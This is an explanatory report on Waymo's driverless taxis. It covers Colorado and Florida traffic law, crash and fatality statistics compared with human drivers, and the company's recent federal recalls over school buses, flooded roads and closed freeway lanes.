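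The section's history lists no amendment after 2019, and Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.85* (2025), a law firm's copy of the 2025 edition, opens with the same rules. There is no sign of a change in 2026 either. In June, the Florida lawyer Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, still relied on the rule that the system is the operator.

### An empty car stops in a traffic lane

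In August 2026, a Waymo spent about an hour stuck in the roadworks on Denver's Colfax Avenue, making U-turns before it finally stopped in a travel lane, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). Suppose that a Waymo does this with nobody inside, that the stop breaks a traffic law, and that a police officer is watching. Here is how the law would apply in each city:

| Question | Denver | Tampa |
|---|---|---|
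| Who is the driver in law? | The 2017 law does not specify anyone | The driving system |
| Who can the officer cite? | Unsettled, though Waymo is the obvious candidate | Section 316.85 does not specify a person or company, though again Waymo is the obvious candidate |
| Who pays if someone is hurt? | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, with compulsory insurance behind the robotaxi |
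| What can the city do? | Enforce the driving rules that apply to everyone | Enforce traffic law and manage its roads, but add no requirements for the cars |

When someone is at the wheel, it is clear who gets the ticket. After a Waymo parked in a Denver bike lane during testing, the company said a human specialist was driving, and in Denver the person behind the wheel gets the ticket for that, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Blames Human Driver For Self-Driving Taxi Screw Up*. Owners of private cars cannot blame the software either. Blyn (2026), in *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*, reported that police issued a public warning after a man they had stopped for speeding in Parker, near Denver, denied responsibility because his car was driving itself. Colorado State Patrol's *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible* likewise advises that officers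 will still cite the driver when automation is on, but it does not cover cars without a driver.

Police can also cite a human driver who causes a crash with a driverless car. After a chain-reaction crash in August pushed a vehicle into an empty Waymo in Denver, police cited the driver at fault for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

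Responsibility is harder to assign when an empty car stops on Colfax. Colorado's law defines a "human operator" as someone in the vehicle with immediate access to the controls, so a remote worker does not qualify. The rules on physical driving still apply to the system, so the stop can be a violation, but the 2017 law does not identify who must answer for it. One violation would not prove that the system is incapable of obeying the law. If Waymos kept making the same illegal stop, the State Patrol would have a better argument that the cars needed its approval, and it could try to use its power to impound them.

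In Tampa, the officer would know that the automated driving system was the operator, but software cannot pay a fine. Ticketing can be awkward even where the law makes a company responsible, as in Texas. In Austin, the citation goes to the registered owner, and the officer has to write a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). Ticketing a human driver takes a few minutes. Austin's police had issued only six citations to driverless cars by June 2026, but because each one takes extra work, the low number is poor evidence that the cars rarely break the law.

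If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and another car hits them, Colorado's 2017 law leaves liability to existing state, federal and common law. The cyclist could claim that Waymo was negligent, that the driving system was defective, or that the other driver was at fault, and a court might divide the blame.

Florida's law differs less from Colorado's than it appears to. The rule that the system is the operator applies "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the traffic code, so it does not by itself decide who owes the cyclist money. Smatko found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous car. The insurance requirement means there should be money available if Waymo is liable, but the cyclist still has to prove that it is. The 2019 law also exempts a car with nobody in it from certain duties after a crash, including the duty to give information and help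 the injured.

Neither Denver nor Tampa could ban Waymo from the street where this happened while allowing other cars, though both could close the lane to everyone. Denver could ticket the car under its ordinary parking and traffic rules if it can determine whom to ticket, but a higher fine for driverless cars would probably count as a different standard. Tampa could not charge Waymo a special robotaxi fee to cover the police officer's time.

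### The argument over light rules

Supporters of these laws want the same rules across the whole state. Waymo's Denver zone appears to include part of Glendale, a small city that Denver surrounds, so if each city set its own rules, a short ride could be subject to two sets. Colorado's legislators made this argument in the text of the 2017 law, citing older and disabled people whose trips to shops and services cross city limits.

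Polis welcomed Waymo to Colorado and said that autonomous driving, "done right, will improve safety on our streets". Lew defended the lack of state oversight as appropriate until self-driving vehicles are established, because they were "operating in a fairly controlled environment". That was reasonable in late 2025, when Waymo had a dozen cars in Denver with specialists aboard, but the argument is weaker now that the cars drive without them and carry the public.

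Light rules can also bring the service to people sooner. Rory Diamond, a city councilman in Jacksonville, Florida, wants robotaxis to replace the city's driverless shuttles, which he says cost $360 a ride. He told News4Jax (*Jacksonville city councilman pushing to roll out Waymo*) that the $7 million already spent could have bought 70,000 rides at $10 each. The correct figure is 700,000, which strengthens his case if Waymo would charge $10.

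The four launches only modestly support this argument. Tampa went from plan to public riders the fastest, but San Diego took only about two weeks longer despite California's two permits, and Denver, which required no approval for the driving system, was the slowest. Waymo's preparations seem to have mattered more than the law. The clearest benefit of Florida's approach is that it prevents local bans, which city leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed (Muller, 2026). That protection has not mattered in Tampa so far, since Mayor Jane Castor welcomed Waymo.

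Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents the state's cities and towns, calls the 2017 law "blanket approval". He told the Denver Post that if a member asked whom to talk to at the state about these cars, he wouldn't know. The Post also reported that Denver's transport officials did not know where Waymo kept its cars, and that city and state authorities could not say whether the cars would share information about riders or whether police would use their recordings.

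Policy analyst Cooper Lohr made a similar case in Florida. He doesn't oppose the technology, but he wants states to make sure it is safe before companies deploy it, and more data before anyone declares robotaxis safer than human drivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had recorded at least 888 collisions involving autonomous vehicles since 2019 by the time the Post wrote about Denver. That count is of little use for judging safety without the mileage, but it gives the public a starting point.

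Bommer and Lohr have the better argument about data, and it is compatible with a single statewide standard. California also regulates the cars at state level, and it demands far more from the companies. Colorado could do the same by having one agency collect and publish reports of crashes, blocked lanes and traffic violations, without making a Waymo drive differently in Glendale than in Denver. The 2017 ban on separate standards might give a company grounds to challenge a reporting requirement that applied only to driverless cars, so the legislature would do best to write that requirement into the law.

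## Does Waymo crash less than human drivers?

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a safety driver aboard. Researchers can use the two to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's cars very probably have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they have driven most. They have not yet driven enough miles to show whether the same is true of deaths, and there is almost no evidence from the four new cities.

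### How to calculate the rate

Waymo's analysis to the end of June 2026 covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five cities. The rates that Waymo publishes imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury over that distance:

183 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 crashes per million miles

The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower (1 − 0.67/3.77). The division is easy, and nearly all the argument is about the 3.77. Waymo builds it from police records in four steps:

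1. It counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and divides by the miles people drive there.
2. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
4. It adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police.

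Whether a human benchmark counts vehicles or crashes affects how Waymo compares with human drivers. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

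Waymo corrects for unreported crashes using an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Since the other 68% are reported, Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each of its cities.

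Chance also affects the result. If the same cars drove the same distance again, they would probably not have exactly 183 crashes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit this count reasonably well, runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. The interval is proportionally much wider when there are only a few crashes.

### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers don't report such scrapes to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A raw count of Waymo's reports is therefore a poor measure of danger, so researchers focus on outcomes that are recorded in similar ways for Waymo and human drivers.

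| Outcome | What it means | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Someone in the crash reported an injury, however slight | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | An airbag went off in at least one vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the Waymo | An airbag went off in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | Police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

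The injury categories cover everyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. All four categories count crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo corrects only the any-injury benchmark for unreported crashes. The other three comparisons are probably slightly unfair to Waymo, because people are more likely than Waymo to leave a crash unreported.

### Where the 94% and 95% come from

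Waymo's advertising uses its figure for serious-injury crashes. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles through the end of March. By September, it had data through the end of June and reported 95% fewer.

The 95% is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers at the benchmark rate. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, gave 92%, which also works out to three crashes. So the percentage rose because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without a serious crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 20 at the benchmark rate.

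Three is a small count, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events. Under that method, a count of three is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The difference between 94% and 95% therefore means little, but luck alone can't plausibly explain the gap between 3 and 58.

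Missing police reports are a more realistic worry. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and it has to request each report. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown" and leaves it out of the total, so the figures for the newest months are the most likely to change. Even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

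Waymo went further in September, writing that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It got 841 by subtracting the number of injury crashes its cars had from the number the benchmark predicts, assuming one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong for an estimate like this, which would be closer to 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo's improvement over the benchmark varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 7 with pedestrians against a predicted 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169, and these made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little about the driver behind it, though it can avoid braking unexpectedly.

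A common objection to the comparison is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people in them to get hurt. But empty seats can explain only a small part of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

The other objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo replies that the average is what its cars would replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models and 92% fewer than all human drivers, so the age of the car makes little difference. How Waymo would compare with a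 careful driver remains unknown.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the researchers removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of adjusting the human figures.

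The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with highly automated cars. Merging records of the same event left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there had been no real crash. Three researchers then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

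Only 159 crashes passed, including the doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same metropolitan areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The obvious weakness is that the result depends on three people's judgement of short, partly redacted descriptions, most of which the companies wrote. But that judgement would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. The researchers set aside 308 of the sample's 372 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those 308 were crashes that people normally report.

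Across all companies, 16% of the excluded crashes had some sign of police involvement in the record, so some may have been excluded by mistake. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

The researchers also thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end collisions, a Waymo hit another car twice, while other drivers hit a Waymo 13 times. The researchers found no improvement for cyclists, who were involved in three crashes, slightly more than the human rate predicts. Waymo's finding of 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists deserves more weight because it is based on over five times the mileage, but this study doesn't confirm it.

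"On a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers," David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute is independent of Waymo but relied on the company's own mileage figures, and no federal rule requires any company to publish such figures. The data also stop in 2024, before the Ojai carried anyone.

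### Why the two studies differ by city

The two analyses have fairly similar results overall but very different ones for San Francisco. The institute found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Most of the difference comes from the figures used for human drivers.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury rate in Waymo's analysis | Human injury rate in Teoh and colleagues |
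|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference, but without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Geography presumably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most.

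Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a taxi working in downtown San Francisco should not be compared with suburban traffic, but the result depends heavily on that one adjustment. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's rate for every reported injury with the institute's lower, uncorrected human rate. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco and, using its overall rate of 0.67, 55% lower across the four cities the institute studied. The periods don't match, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the true reduction in injury crashes is at least half and quite possibly around 80%.

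In Austin, the institute found Waymo 3% worse than human drivers, but that figure is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The table shows that the human rates in Waymo's analysis vary more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. This is better evidence than the shorter launch schedule for Waymo's claim that it has learned to drive in general. Waymo's percentage reduction in a city therefore depends heavily on how badly people drive there. If Denver's human drivers turn out to be as safe as Phoenix's, Waymo's reduction will look smaller in Denver than in San Francisco, even if its cars drive equally well in both.

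### The New York study that its authors retracted

Three days before the institute published, a study with the opposite message made headlines. The Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College in New York worked on it with Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less driving in the city. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argued that Waymo should be compared with professional drivers because robotaxis would replace them. The study found that crashes with a death or serious injury were one and a half times as frequent for Waymo as for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

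The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison. They cited discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes and in how city agencies define such crashes, according to an editor's note on the Gothamist article *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026, last modified 7 August).

The claim was weak even before that. According to an opinion article in City Journal, it compared Waymo's three serious crashes in 220 million miles with the New York fleet's 16 in 1.75 billion, or 0.014 per million miles against 0.009. The report's confidence intervals were 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the New York drivers, so the New York range fell entirely within Waymo's. The researchers acknowledged that Waymo's rate might be comparable, but most headlines left this out.

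A bigger problem was that the sources defined serious injury differently. Police reports in Waymo's cities and in New York count a broad range of injuries as serious. The figure for New York's professional drivers came from the city's taxi regulator, which counts only "critical" injuries, meaning those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. According to City Journal, New York traffic as a whole had about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. The professional drivers had 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal, an oddly high share that would mean their crashes almost never caused a serious injury without also killing someone.

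If the professionals' crashes followed the citywide pattern, they would have had about 190 serious ones, and Waymo's rate would be roughly an eighth of theirs. Because this estimate depends on that assumption, it doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than professional drivers. The same study found 67% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for the professionals, but the retraction seems to cover the whole safety comparison. The study also compared crashes in different cities, and New York's traffic is slow.

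The study's question is still worth asking because someone in Tampa who takes a Waymo may well be giving up an Uber rather than their own car. As of early December, Open Plans called Waymo's record "encouraging" on the page for its report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, but still asked for a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

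The original claim reached Tampa six weeks before Waymo carried its first public riders there. NewsRadio WFLA's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) was wrong even about what the study measured, because Waymo has never carried the public in New York and the Waymo crashes in the study happened elsewhere. The article also reports Philip Koopman's view that the data don't yet prove the cars safe, and that Waymo discloses only what the law requires. Waymo does disclose its mileage voluntarily, however, and none of these studies would have been possible without it.

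### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo by mid-August 2026.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light, according to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*. A person in one of the other cars died. The Waymo was empty and standing still, and Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that nobody was blaming it.
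- **A motorcyclist's death.** The rider hit a Waymo that was signalling a turn and waiting for a pedestrian, and then another vehicle struck the rider, as City Journal describes it. It adds that Waymo did not get the blame.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported this one within days, so the account is an early one.

The San Francisco crash and the crash with the motorcyclist are two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's count. The Dallas crash happened after the data end, in a city that the analysis doesn't cover. A July crash in Los Angeles also happened after the data end. By Waymo's account, a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo. The pedestrian was critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).

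The human benchmark includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. Leaving out similar Waymo crashes, such as those in which a car is hit while waiting at a red light, would make Waymo look better than it is.

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to study them. If a fleet is expected to have λ fatal crashes over some distance, the chance of having none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So if a fleet has had no fatal crashes, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3 divided by its mileage. This is called the rule of three, and it is the usual way to show how much mileage is needed.

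Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need:

3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles without a death

With no fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national rate. It has passed that distance but has had two fatal crashes, which raises the requirement to about 525 million miles. At the national rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would bring about 3.3 deaths, and a fleet no safer than that would have two or fewer more than a third of the time.

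The national rate isn't a perfect match because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%.

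Waymo's record on deaths looks promising but falls just short of the usual standard of proof, and one more fatal crash would leave it further short. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to publish a separate fatality rate. In January, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". That answer is still right about deaths but now seems too cautious about injuries, at least in Waymo's case.

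Waymo offers simulations as evidence about fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in their place. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths from familiar causes such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

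### What a year in one new city could prove

None of the miles in these studies come from Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas or Tampa. If Waymo ran 100 cars in one of these cities and each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 5.5 million miles a year. The table shows how many crashes to expect over that distance if the cars only matched the human benchmark, or if they matched Waymo's record elsewhere.

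| Crashes in one year | At the human benchmark | At Waymo's rate in other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Any injury | 21 | 3.7 |

The serious-injury row uses a round benchmark of 0.2 per million miles, and the others use Waymo's averages across its five cities. Human drivers would have about one serious crash over the same miles in a year. The chance that they would have none, by the formula used for deaths, is e^(−1.1), or one in three. A year without a serious crash in Denver would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo drives better than people there. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 15 million miles without a serious crash, or nearly three years of driving for this fleet.

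One serious crash would not show that the launch had failed, either. Even if the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one serious crash in a given city in a given year, and about 20% across four such cities.

Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but 8.6 million miles is too little driving for that figure to be conclusive. Over that distance, human drivers at the city's benchmark rate would have had only about two serious crashes, and they would have had none roughly 15% of the time.

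Injury crashes would give an answer much sooner. If a city's benchmark predicted 21 in a year and Waymo had four, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Injury crashes and airbag deployments are therefore the better early measures for Tampa or Denver, while a single terrible crash is a reason to investigate its cause.

If 100 cars had run in Denver every day from 1 September to early December, they would have covered only about 1.4 million miles. Human drivers would probably have had no serious crash over that distance either, and the real fleets started smaller than this example.

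Waymo could combine data from its new and old cities, which would solve the shortage of miles but hide any city where the cars do worse. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its crash rate nor the human one includes driving in snow. Teoh told Orlando's WFTV, in *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026), that new cities with different weather and traffic need data systems that can monitor the cars quickly. For Denver, those systems would have to record how many miles the cars drive in snow as well as how often they crash.

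## Recalls, federal investigations and emergency scenes

Waymo's record with federal regulators includes driving mistakes as well as crashes. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes. A crash rate would leave out most of these mistakes because the cars usually hit nothing.

### How a software recall works

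A recall of an ordinary car usually means a trip to the garage. Waymo owns its driverless cars and can fix them by sending new software, so the repair may be finished before the public hears about the recall. The steps are roughly these:

1. Waymo spots a pattern in how its cars behave, or someone outside the company points it out.
2. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides what to do immediately, such as sending an urgent update or keeping the cars off certain roads.
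3. The Safety Board, which also approves launches, decides whether to conduct a recall.
4. Waymo files a defect report with NHTSA that describes the problem, the vehicles affected and the remedy. NHTSA gives the recall a number and publishes the report.
5. Waymo updates the fleet, if it hasn't already.
6. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to examine whether the remedy worked.

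Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them, but the law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it.

NHTSA can also start investigating before a recall, in what it calls a preliminary evaluation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of every known school-bus incident, details of any remote assistance, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer such a request faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

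The table lists five recalls from the past year.

| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles | Waymo Driver | Remedy | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation | Software update, finished on 17 November 2025 | NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| Entering flooded roads | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Apparently no permanent fix yet |
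| Entering freeway construction zones | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth | Software update, finished by 29 June | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | No freeway driving | Permanent fix in development |
| Moving off despite police hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | Software update, sent before the filing | Too recent to judge |

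The recall figures count every car that could have the fault, but only a few of those cars showed it. After 13 known cases of cars driving into construction zones, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until children have finished getting on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had folded back its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault.

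Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past to clear the road.

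The system had therefore recognized the bus and begun to yield, but a rule meant to help buses then overrode the rule that protects children getting off them. Waymo sent the error to most of its fleet in a routine update in mid-September, and later sent the fix the same way.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after media coverage of an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. In its opening notice, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

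Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue the recall, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

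Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by early December and 23 by late January, some of them after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported. In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The Austin district told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop giving rides while children were travelling to and from school.

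One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent remote assistance a query asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals", and a worker answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, places that worker in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake was not made at Waymo's centres in the Philippines.

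Six vehicles passed that bus, and investigators identified only the Waymo as driving itself, so human drivers evidently break this law too. But the incident shows how the November update could have worked as Waymo designed it and still left children exposed. The update stopped the car from putting the bus's progress first, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also notes that the total count is not public.

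The update did not end the problem, but it may have made violations less frequent, even though most of the incidents came later. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA has had much longer to collect cases since. Judging the update's effect requires comparing the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation before and after 17 November 2025. NHTSA asked for the data needed to calculate this but has not published a result. If Waymo's point about citations holds up, something Waymo did later may have helped more.

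The recall covered only fifth-generation cars, so the query may reveal little about the Ojais in the new cities.

NHTSA is separately investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to the agency the same day.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt.

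Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads a car may slow for a flooded lane without stopping. It did not explain why, for example whether the system had underestimated the water's depth or had treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger.

The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo described the driving restrictions as an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

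Waymo soon had to supplement the interim remedy. In May, about a week after news of the recall, it had paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). On 10 November, Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, counted three publicly reported flood incidents and wrote that Waymo was still working on a fix.

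Avoiding the water is sensible, but Waymo has to predict where it will be. If a blocked drain floods a street that Waymo considers safe, the car still has to recognize the danger and stop. This recall also covers the sixth-generation system, so it applies to the vans in the new cities. Tampa is the obvious concern because its summer storms can flood streets quickly.

### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put "operational mitigations" in place to help the cars detect closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into active roadworks.

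In a post that month, a passenger said the car carrying him and his girlfriend "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo responded that its cars safely get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The system sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes put so much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard that it chose to drive into the closed lane. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault because in both cases the system applied a reasonable rule where a different one should have taken priority.

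Waymo stopped all freeway driving on 19 May. Its Safety Board first discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The recall update was meant to improve how the cars recognize construction zones, give those zones higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also planned for more remote assistance if a car entered one anyway. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, two weeks before it announced driverless operation in the four new cities.

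The fix lasted about three months. Waymo's cars drove in closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Including the 13 from the spring, there were at least 24 cases.

California's DMV then acted before the federal government did, barring Waymo from driverless driving on every freeway in the state from 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and one that had briefly used the shoulder the next day to try to overtake Highway Patrol vehicles. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

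Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the Burlingame incidents and that its cars had not hit anything. It also suspended freeway driving in its other cities. The California ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

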